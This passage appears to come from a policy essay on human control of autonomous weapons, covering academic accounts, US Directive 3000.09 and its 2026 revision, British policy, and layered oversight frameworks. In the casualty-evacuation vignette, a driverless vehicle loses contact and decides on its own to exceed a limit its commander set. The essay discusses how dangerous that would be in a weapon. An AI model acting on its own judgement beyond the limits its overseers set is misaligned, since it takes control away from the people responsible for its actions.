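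Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, derive three roles for a person from the reasons for wanting human control. As a fail-safe actor, the person prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. Even if machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, they make different ones, such as taking a school bus for an ostrich, which a person would easily catch. As an accountability attractor, the person keeps criminal responsibility possible, because a court needs someone who had the relevant knowledge or intent. As a moral agency enactor, the person ensures that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions, which Amoroso and Tamburrini believe human dignity requires.

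They reject any single formula for all weapons. The Dutch government's approach, which locates control in the planning of an attack, seemed to them too permissive for a drone that searches for hours in a place where civilians may appear. A ban on all autonomy would outlaw Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets and which few people consider a moral problem. They propose rules that match the control to the weapon's task, its surroundings and its abilities, and choose among five levels adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

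1. A person selects the targets and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto.
5. Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 apply by default to every weapon, and less human control requires an exception that states have agreed on. Level 4 might be enough for systems that only shoot down missiles and shells. Level 3 might be enough for targets that people chose in advance, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the operator still effectively chooses the target. A salvo that an operator fires at one particular line of tanks meets that condition, even if the missiles divide the tanks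 among themselves.

In one mode, the British Brimstone missile searches a "kill box" that the operator draws and attacks what it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it, because the missile appears to choose the target. They note that the original version, which worked only in this way, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

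*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sets out three kinds of practical measures that planners can use to maintain human control. Limits on the weapon restrict its types of target and the area and duration of its use, and include fail-safes such as self-deactivation. Limits on the environment keep the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out with barriers and warnings. Measures for human-machine interaction let a trained person supervise the weapon and intervene. Planners can combine these measures. For example, a weapon that nobody can recall might need a smaller area and a shorter flight.

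Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, combines elements of earlier proposals into five facets and shows how they depend on one another. Awareness means knowing the weapon and the situation on the ground. It informs weaponeering, the choice of a weapon and its settings, and context control, the limits on where and when the weapon operates. Together these three support the fourth facet, predicting what the weapon will do, and all four support the fifth, accountability. A failure of awareness therefore affects the other facets. A commander who doesn't know that a drone cannot recognise a hospital will draw the search area badly, mispredict the result and perhaps lack the knowledge that a criminal conviction requires. Kwik names three such failures: ignorance of the system, ignorance of the surroundings, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's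 output without enough checking.

| Account | What it asks of the operator or commander | What it asks of the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Keep an accurate picture of what the AI can do; accept responsibility for one's own part | Define where the system may work; give nobody more responsibility than power |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Choose the targets; under agreed exceptions, approve or veto them | Negotiate exceptions with other states; build systems that explain their suggestions; teach operators the systems' limits |
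| ICRC and SIPRI | Supervise, and intervene when the situation changes | Restrict targets, area and duration; keep weapon and civilians apart; provide a means to intervene |
| Kwik | Know the weapon and the place; choose settings and limits to suit both; predict the effects | Train against ignorance and automation bias; keep people accountable |

### The complaint that the term is vague

Early users of the term soon dropped Article 36's qualifier about individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found that people might mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Ekelhof (2019) wrote in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that nobody knew what the concept meant in practice. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook supports the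 standard but calls it useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement. According to a 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the word "meaningful" has lost meaning as states have argued over it.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, argue that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to define the concept together. Amoroso and Tamburrini also see some use in the ambiguity, because it lets governments discuss control without first agreeing on what autonomy is. According to The Cove, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. However, the negotiating text in Geneva now uses other words.

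The complaint was fair in 2013 but is weaker now, because later accounts are specific enough to give conflicting results for a particular missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not exempt Brimstone in its kill box, while Horowitz and Scharre's components would seem to allow it if the operator knew enough about the box. The disagreement is about how much control is enough, which a sharper definition would not settle. Numerical scoring does not settle it either. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores control on five weighted dimensions, but the weights are only illustrative.

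### Older weapons and the "ban in disguise"

In a 2014 statement, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) goes further in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, arguing that if control requires a person to oversee each attack as it happens, no out-of-the-loop weapon can qualify and the standard becomes a "ban in disguise". It would also rule out some missile defences that have been in service for decades.

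Wood believes that people can control such weapons by what they do before launch. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, launch it at night when farmers are at home, set a short time limit and require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks. In his terms the weapon then extends their will, because it follows a policy that people wrote, even if none of them is there when it fires.

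Wood also rejects tracking as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it. His example is an office thermostat, which cannot respond to the fact that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and will fall ill in a cold room. The owner still controls the thermostat, and an owner who forgets to turn up the heat has neglected a duty without losing control. Wood adds that the law of armed conflict does not require a weapon to respond to reasons.

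Part of this criticism is mistaken. Article 36 asked for "adequate" information rather than full awareness, allowed several target objects in one attack, and counted limits of area and time as a form of control. The campaigners who do want a ban say so openly. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, defines fully autonomous weapons by their lack of meaningful human control, and Human Rights Watch calls for their prohibition.

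The thermostat is a better objection, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that tracking applies to people and machine together. A thermostat and its owner together respond to the colleague's illness only if the owner is attentive. Wood uses "control" to establish who answers for an outcome. He accepts that a soldier who launches a weapon knowing it might mistake a bulldozer for a tank remains in control when it makes that mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want control to make such mistakes less likely.

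The comparison with older weapons has limits too. An artillery shell lands soon after firing, near where the crew aimed. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli drone, can search for up to nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that a commander can be confident for that long that a crowded battlefield still resembles what they planned for. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a malfunction could also recur against many targets. Wood himself wants narrow limits on time and area, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. The remaining dispute is mostly about how narrow the limits must be, and Wood's case is convincing only where commanders can predict what will enter the area.

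Wood's argument is more troubling for decision-support systems. Someone who plans the limits of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand. An analyst who receives a recommendation from software sees the machine's answer first and may simply defer to it, which Wood calls offloading one's will. Such an analyst is very close to the person who presses a button when a light comes on. A person who approves every strike could then have less control than one who launches a weapon and cannot recall it. Wood grants that good design and training can prevent this, and he argues from known human biases without measuring how often analysts defer in this way.

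### Control as a means to other ends

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, objects that people value control because it is supposed to provide safety, someone to hold responsible, and respect for human dignity. If a ship's defences protect civilians and crew better without a person in the loop, safety cannot be the reason for keeping one there. She also sees no moral difference between picking one target and describing a class of targets when the information is of the same quality.

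Davidovic's most original argument is that testing can make operators' agreement with a weapon's recommendations weaker evidence of their own judgement. Developers test the weapon together with its operators. When operators wrongly distrust a correct recommendation, perhaps because something on the screen resembles a school bus, the developers change the display until the operators accept it. This makes the combined system more accurate. The lawyer Lena Trabucco raises a related doubt in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An operator may react differently to a 95 per cent chance that a target is hostile than to a 5 per cent chance that it is not, though the two are equivalent. Davidovic fears that armed forces will settle for the appearance of control and neglect other remedies, including not using AI at all for some tasks.

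Trabucco also questions whether Article 36's requirements add anything. She argues that the law already obliges attackers to gather information, and that accountability comes after the attack and does not change how the weapon behaves. Requiring a positive action does change the weapon's behavior, but it sacrifices the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. Article 36 would probably accept that loss of speed. On the law, it argued that existing rules do not explicitly require human control over each attack, as the British doctrine note had shown by calling fully autonomous attacks potentially legal.

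Davidovic is largely right about safety. Experiments are needed to show whether a person improves the results, and the answer will vary between a ship under missile attack and a drone over a city. Amoroso and Tamburrini's fail-safe argument, that people catch mistakes machines don't, is also a hypothesis to be tested, and it fails if the operator has no time to look. Responsibility is different, because a court cannot convict a commander who had neither knowledge nor intent, however well the weapon performed on average. Responsibility itself therefore requires human control. Those who hold that only a moral agent may decide to kill would not accept any safety record as a substitute for human control, and experiments cannot settle whether they are right.

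## Appropriate judgement and human command

American policy on autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not use the term "meaningful human control". Much of that judgement can come from people who design, test and approve a weapon long before anyone fires it. A group of Australian researchers has since proposed that officers should command machines much as they command junior officers, by telling them what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. Both approaches allow for strikes that nobody is watching, and rely on the judgement people exercise beforehand, when they prepare the weapon and give it orders.

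### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the original version of November 2012. It applies from design to use, and to weapons with or without AI. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. Under the last exclusion, a decision-support program such as Maven can help choose targets without going through the directive's reviews, unless one accepts the CSIS argument that targeting software is itself a weapon system.

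The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, needs no further intervention by "an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator", as Enemark told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*. Dropping "human" changed little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if its design lets someone stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

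A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets. All tanks of a certain model are not a specific group. Homing missiles that find their target after launch also qualify if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. A missile's category therefore depends on both its design and how the crew uses it.

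### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of judgement when using them. The directive does not define "appropriate levels of judgement" in its glossary, or specify anywhere how much judgement is enough or when a person must exercise it.

Other paragraphs make the phrase more specific. Testing and training must provide enough confidence that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. The interface must make clear to trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do, show them the system's status, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services certify that operators have had suitable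 training. Commanders must also understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy, including what an enemy might do to it.

Much of this applies supervisory control through regulation. A status display lets the operator monitor the system, and shutdown procedures let the operator intervene. The directive divides the work among more people than the engineering model does, including lawyers, testers and senior officials who do not work directly with the operator.

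There is a good case for leaving the amount of judgement open. A ship's crew under missile attack has no time to approve each shot, while a team hunting one vehicle in a town may have hours. A rule strict enough for the town would leave the ship undefended. The directive assigns the difficult questions to officials who have time and technical staff, and gives them the power to refuse. The Australian commander who had ninety seconds to approve an ally's recommendation also had formal authority, but little opportunity to use it. The proposals for meaningful human control are more detailed about what a person should know and do, but most don't name an official who must sign before a weapon goes ahead.

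The word "appropriate" sets no minimum for human judgement. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, and the officials who decide what is appropriate belong to the department that wants the weapon. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure for what is acceptable. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, the standard is much weaker than what campaigners for meaningful human control want. It is also hard to enforce from outside, because Congress can ask whether a review took place but has no measure for whether the reviewers required enough judgement.

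### One weapon's route through the reviews

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that hunts mobile rocket launchers. A crew launches it from a truck towards an area a commander has marked on a map. It searches for up to forty minutes, using a camera and software trained to recognise one model of launcher, and dives onto the first match.

The Army first has to classify the drone. It would be semi-autonomous if an operator had assigned it to a particular battery of launchers that a scout had found. Because it can also search for any launcher of the right model, it counts as autonomous. A weapon with both modes needs the senior review unless an exemption applies.

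Four kinds of weapon are exempt from that review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only equipment, such as incoming missiles, as targets.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, again by attacking only equipment.
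4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The drone attacks equipment, but it searches for launchers instead of defending something nearby, so none of these exemptions applies. It needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering on the second panel. The table lists the main things the panels check.

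| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its interface, its doctrine and the training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | Testers have assessed performance, including against enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
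| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards work, and someone monitors for changes in the surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the first review, the Army would explain that the commander exercises human judgement by choosing the area, checking what civilian traffic uses it and setting the search time. The officials would want to know what the drone does after forty minutes without a match. If it is out of an operator's radio range, it has to end the mission by itself, perhaps by disarming and crashing in a safe place.

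Then the testers try to mislead the drone. They put out decoys, jam its navigation and park lorries loaded with pipes in the search area. They also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The drone might attack a pipe lorry in three trials out of a hundred, and the directive does not specify whether that is too many. The officials could send the software back for more work, restrict the drone to areas without civilian lorries, or accept the rate. Any of these would count under the directive as a human judgement about the use of force.

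Approval covers the weapon as tested. If the enemy starts disguising launchers as buses and the Army retrains the software to find them, the drone may need both reviews again, because its algorithms and targets have changed. It needs them only if the change takes it "substantially" outside the earlier approval, and a working group of officials can advise on whether it does. Regional commanders must use the drone in line with its design, testing and approval.

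The Army could also try to save time through an urgent-need waiver, which any of the reviewing officials may request from the deputy secretary. The waiver removes the senior review, but the directive's separate rules on testing, training and legal review still apply. A commander may therefore receive a drone that lawyers and testers have examined but that no senior panel has judged as a whole.

The directive's exemptions remove senior review in some of the cases where an operator is least able to correct the weapon. A gun that defends a base against drones under an operator's supervision needs testing but no senior review, although the operator may have only seconds to recognise a mistake. The case for exempting such weapons is that they have existed for decades, protect people, and attack only equipment. Patriot also fits this description, but it fired on friendly forces after misclassifying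 them.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It also requires an annual review of the directive. The update must follow the memorandum's general policy, which calls for faster adoption of AI and an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

The same policy calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it as needed. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment" and mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. Nguyen and Horowitz, fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, discuss how the memorandum keeps accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than giving it to outside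 regulators. The directive similarly has the department judge its own weapons.

The order is defensible in itself. More than ten years passed between the first two versions of the directive, which is far too slow for AI. The memorandum also calls for common testing methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range, so it does not treat all testing as an obstacle. Just Security argued in July for updating the Pentagon's definitions without overhauling them, and a 90-day revision could have done that.

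Senator Ruben Gallego objected mainly to the haste of the revision. In a letter of 12 June (Senator Gallego's office, 2026), he doubted that the department had analysed how a quick revision might increase the risks to American forces. He worried about friendly fire and harm to civilians, and linked both to American bases abroad. If an autonomous weapon killed people in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy could try to bring this about by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this danger, whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He also asked about recommendations from decision-support systems, which the directive largely leaves out.

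He presents careful review as a military advantage, so his argument is harder to dismiss as a humanitarian constraint on the armed forces. But it depends on whether inadequate review is a greater risk than delay. Fielding a weapon late can also lead to deaths, and he does not compare the two risks in the letter.

News searches found no report of a revised directive up to early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have revised it without an announcement, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The public learned of that change only when Bloomberg reported it in June. The 2023 version of the directive is the latest one available.

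A 28 September memorandum on counter-drone weapons gives some idea of where policy is heading. According to ExecutiveGov, it requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and officials are to grant interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The memorandum doesn't change the rules for operating these weapons, but it makes refusing a request more work than approving one, and review only works as a safeguard if reviewers feel able to refuse.

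Two days later Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a military command for autonomous warfare. Meanwhile, a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget, career fields and authority over operational tests. The provision is only in the Senate's bill, and the final law may omit it.

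Section 917 is about organisation, but it could affect how much human judgement goes into a weapon. Under the directive, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets testing standards and approves the test plans of major programmes. It would matter a great deal whether the director kept that role, because a command that both tests and uses autonomous weapons would have an interest in seeing them pass.

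### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

British policy resembles the American standard. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Cove quotes the policy as promising meaningful human control through such involvement, whereas the American directive does not use that term.

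Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) is the ministry's directive on AI. The November 2024 version uses another phrase, "appropriate human oversight", and sets requirements for each of the ministry's five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Because it covers AI in general, it can apply to the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Some of its requirements are loose. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that JSP 936 calls for monitoring performance "at an appropriate rate", and warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use.

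Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, told Computer Weekly that the ministry's claims about AI weapons are "vague to the point of meaninglessness". One British definition supports the complaint. In 2024 the government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. Under that definition, a weapon that chooses all its own targets is not fully autonomous if the ministry considers the human involvement appropriate and someone is accountable for the weapon.

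At the end of May 2026, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, ministers were re-examining the principle that people should always choose the targets, and some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but also an ability to "take the human out of the loop when required". He added that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them, and insisted that his views were consistent with existing policy.

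He may have been right, because the 2022 wording does not require human involvement at the moment of attack, and choosing the area and target type for a missile could count as involvement appropriate to the context. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, but she thought removing them could put considerable pressure on the law governing responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. Making all human involvement optional, however, would contradict the 2022 policy and the statement to the United Nations.

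Later coverage does not report a formal change. In February the government had begun a review of the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that a new government under Andy Burnham then signed agreements on military AI with Ukraine in August and the United States in September. The Ukrainian agreement lets Britain train its systems on battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, it would be hard to tell whether the human involvement in British weapons was appropriate.

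### From control to command

The second position starts from the way armed forces delegate to people. In mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the intended result and the risk that subordinates may take, and lets them decide how to proceed. The practice goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its general philosophy of command, although armies differ in how far they follow it. It is useful because plans go out of date and radios fail. If a lieutenant is ordered to seize a bridge so that a column can cross the river, but finds the bridge destroyed, the lieutenant should look for a ford.

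In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to extend this to machines. Devitt introduced the term in a 2023 paper to mean something more limited, instructions written in advance on what an autonomous weapon may do in a range of situations. Devitt modelled these on the directives that patients write about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues would give the machine more freedom, including to divide up its mission and delegate parts to other machines.

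The proposal's distinction between command and control comes from Australian military doctrine. Command includes holding responsibility, authority and accountability, as well as deciding and leading. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinate units carry out their orders. Under the proposal, a person keeps command by deciding why a mission takes place and what it must achieve, while the machine takes over much of the control. The commander still keeps some control in the engineering sense, which includes setting limits for the machine.

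Hepworth and colleagues argue on practical grounds against supervision during the attack. Such supervision depends on a steady radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. It also fits poorly with how armed forces assign responsibility through command. An officer answers for a unit's orders, training and discipline without watching every soldier. If this works for people, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, Hepworth and colleagues see no reason a similar arrangement could not work for machines.

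Hepworth and colleagues criticise a narrow version of meaningful human control, in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. Article 36 and the ICRC also count limits on area, time and targets that people set before launch, so much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command would already qualify as control under those accounts. Hepworth and colleagues also suggest that it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has successfully deployed, but the Harpy seems to be one under the American definition they cite. Cole and Wilkinson report that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians.

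### A wounded soldier and a driverless vehicle

Hepworth and colleagues use a hypothetical casualty evacuation to show how command of a machine might work. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack and needs surgery. Headquarters refuses to send a helicopter because of the threat from surface-to-air weapons, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which experts have tested and certified for such missions.

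The commander tells the vehicle aloud what the mission must achieve. It proposes three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered track that debris may block, and a well-hidden route that is slow and steep. The commander chooses the covered track and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a change of route will add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

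Dry ground produces more dust than expected, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only workable detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends the commander a message, but it has no reception. It evaluates the detour against the commander's intent, relaxes the limit and goes ahead. When the message arrives, the commander approves the detour after the fact, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

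Most of this is supervisory control of the kind Sheridan described. The commander plans, sets goals and limits, follows the vehicle's reports and can change its orders, and the vehicle reviews its own performance afterwards. The new element is that, at the fallen tree, the vehicle decides its orders justify exceeding a limit its commander set.

This freedom is sensible for an ambulance, and few people would want it to wait beside the tree while the soldier died. The same freedom would be dangerous in a weapon. If the drone that hunts rocket launchers lost contact and detected a launcher just outside its search area, it could attack on the grounds that destroying launchers was the purpose of the mission. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area to stop or get more input from an operator. The commander could authorise some extra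 distance in advance, but that distance would then be part of the limits. The vehicle in the vignette uses no force itself, so the vignette leaves open how much initiative a machine should have when its mission is to kill.

### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Hepworth and colleagues compare their vehicle with six principles of mission command that recur in the doctrines of Western armies. They start from Bunker's 2020 assessment of armed robots, written for the Association of the United States Army, and revise four of its answers.

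| Principle | What it asks for | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate have confidence in each other | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Both see the problem and the mission in the same way | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | The subordinate grasps the purpose, method and desired result | Yes and no | Yes |
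| Mission orders | Orders say what to achieve and leave open how | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | The subordinate acts independently within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Both weigh risks and act decisively | Yes | Yes |

The revised answers rest largely on the vignette. The vehicle shows initiative and interprets its orders well because the vignette was written that way. The table therefore describes what a future machine would have to do, and is not evidence that a machine can do it. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle is fictional and that shared understanding between people and machines remains a research problem. They write that researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but have neither measured nor defined a machine's understanding of people. Without such a measure or definition, it is hard to see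 how commanders could confirm that a machine had understood their intent, except by testing its behaviour.

A human subordinate brings this understanding from a lifetime outside the army. The lieutenant at the ruined bridge knows, without being told, that the column should not cross through a hospital courtyard. Hepworth and colleagues propose giving the machine constraints and preferences that resemble the legal, ethical and military considerations a commander would weigh, and training people and machines together. They don't try to predict everything the machine will do, and accept that doing so may be impossible. This is a serious problem for a weapon, because a commander who launches one has to judge in advance whether its attacks will be lawful. Constraints help with that judgement only if they rule out unlawful attacks.

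Subordinates can also refuse orders. Soldiers must disobey an order that is plainly criminal, and a good officer will object to one that defeats its own purpose. Hepworth and colleagues do not discuss refusal. Designers could build in a similar check, for example software that blocks an attack on a marked hospital. But it would block only the kinds of order it was built to recognise, whereas a soldier can object to an order that nobody foresaw.

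Hepworth and colleagues also do not discuss punishment. The threat of prison for firing on civilians against orders is part of what makes it reasonable to give lieutenants so much freedom, and no comparable threat applies to a machine. They would give robots the equivalent of a rank, but only to show what each is fit to do. They also warn against treating robots as people. In their example, an infantry platoon grows fond of a supply vehicle that follows the sergeant around like a dog, though it does so only because of a quirk in its programming.

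They do offer an account of accountability that doesn't depend on treating the machine as guilty. They argue that a chain of human decisions always lies behind the deployment of a weapon, so responsibility cannot vanish. They would assess it at the level of the military unit, using the rules and doctrine that already govern how its members work together. This could work well for finding out what went wrong, changing procedures and compensating victims, none of which requires a single culprit.

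Criminal responsibility is harder to establish when designers, trainers, operators and commanders share accountability, because none of them may have known enough to be convicted. If a lieutenant exceeds an order, a court can examine the reasons of both the lieutenant and the commander, but if a machine does so, the court can examine only the commander's, and the commander may honestly say that the order did not allow the action. For weapons, armed forces could reduce this difficulty by naming in advance the person who answers for any initiative the machine takes, and by giving that person the authority to deny the machine that freedom.

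## Oversight in layers, before, during and after use

A commander can be responsible for a machine's actions and still lack the means to prevent its mistakes. Suppose the drone that hunts rocket launchers destroys a lorry loaded with pipes. The commander chose the search area, but other people picked the training images, accepted three mistaken attacks in a hundred trials, and wrote the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may use weapons). Some researchers conclude that no operator or commander can oversee such a system alone. They would divide oversight among several institutions and continue it throughout the system's life, from its design to the inquiry after an attack.

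The best-known version is the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, which Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum published in 2021. Santoni de Sio had earlier helped devise the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, call the framework perhaps the most comprehensive in the research literature.

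### Why a control loop leaves nobody to explain

In her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) argues that meaningful human control is not enough. She finds the term too vague. She also argues that engineers and soldiers normally take control to include the power to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which people lose once they launch an autonomous weapon. This second argument depends on a narrow definition of autonomous weapons, since the American directive also includes weapons that an operator can stop. Her case for oversight rests more on the need for somebody to explain an attack afterwards.

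The framework takes its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. People are accountable when they must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, which can question them, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Accountability is one kind of control. Orders and regulations are another, because they direct what people do without requiring them to explain it. An accountable person is not necessarily guilty, since the explanation may show that an attack was justified.

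An engineer's control loop compares what a system does with its goal and corrects the difference. Thermostats and heat-seeking missiles both work this way. The loop can work perfectly while the missile flies at the wrong vehicle, because the loop does not check whether the goal is right. It also does not make anyone responsible for explaining the result. Engineers often have no clear body to answer to. They work for markets, states and science at once, and mostly rely on professional codes with little institutional force.

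Verdiesen and her co-authors identify three accountability gaps that can follow:

- In a technical gap, nobody can retrieve the information on how the machine reached its decision, so its operator cannot give a meaningful account of the attack.
- In a socio-technical gap, the information exists and an expert could interpret it, but the operators lack the skill or knowledge. They may also lack the motivation if they expect no questions.
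- In a governance gap, people could explain what they did but no institution makes them. Junior staff then also lack protection against blame for decisions that their institution made.

The drone that hit the lorry might have kept no record of why it selected that target, a record that only the manufacturer can read, or one that the crew understands but nobody requests. A better flight recorder would help only in the first case.

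### The nine cells and the Dutch instruments

The framework is a grid of three layers, each divided into the phases before, during and after deployment. The technical layer covers the machine, the socio-technical layer covers the people who work with it, and the governance layer covers the institutions that supervise both. Verdiesen and her co-authors filled the grid first from academic literature and then with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for ordinary weapons.

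| Cell | What it should contain | Dutch instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, before | Institutions with clear roles, so that everyone knows who answers to whom | Mission mandate from the United Nations or NATO |
| Governance, during | Supervision of the operation by an institution; the literature offered no method | The targeting process |
| Governance, after | A forum that can demand an account and impose sanctions | Mission evaluation for parliament |
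| Socio-technical, before | Operators who know what the system can do and set suitable limits | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility |
| Socio-technical, during | Operators who understand what the system is doing and can influence it | Forward air controller, who controls the release of weapons |
| Socio-technical, after | People who can inspect the system's behaviour and account for it | After-action report |
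| Technical, before | The right input from people | Weapon control status, which sets the level of control over a weapon |
| Technical, during | Feedback that keeps the system on its goal | Guidance in some missiles; most weapons have none after launch |
| Technical, after | A result, and a process behind it, that people can verify | Battle damage assessment |

Before a mission, decisions pass down the grid. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which determine the options for weapon control status. Afterwards, information passes back up. The battle damage assessment informs the after-action report, which should inform the evaluation for parliament.

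The after-action report looks like the strongest of these instruments. Dutch forces file one after each use of a weapon and send it through the military police to the Public Prosecution Office, so an institution outside the armed forces learns of every case. The governance instruments are looser. A mandate describes the mission's tasks but not particular weapons. The published evaluation mentions the rules of engagement and how often forces used their weapons. The government sometimes orders a second review five years later, but no rule requires one.

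Lessons from the evaluation also rarely inform the next mandate, perhaps because a national government writes the evaluation and the UN or NATO writes the mandate. Verdiesen and her co-authors recommend using evaluations to shape later mandates. The armed forces more readily revise their own rules of engagement after a bad report, since they don't need another institution's agreement.

### What changes when the weapon is autonomous

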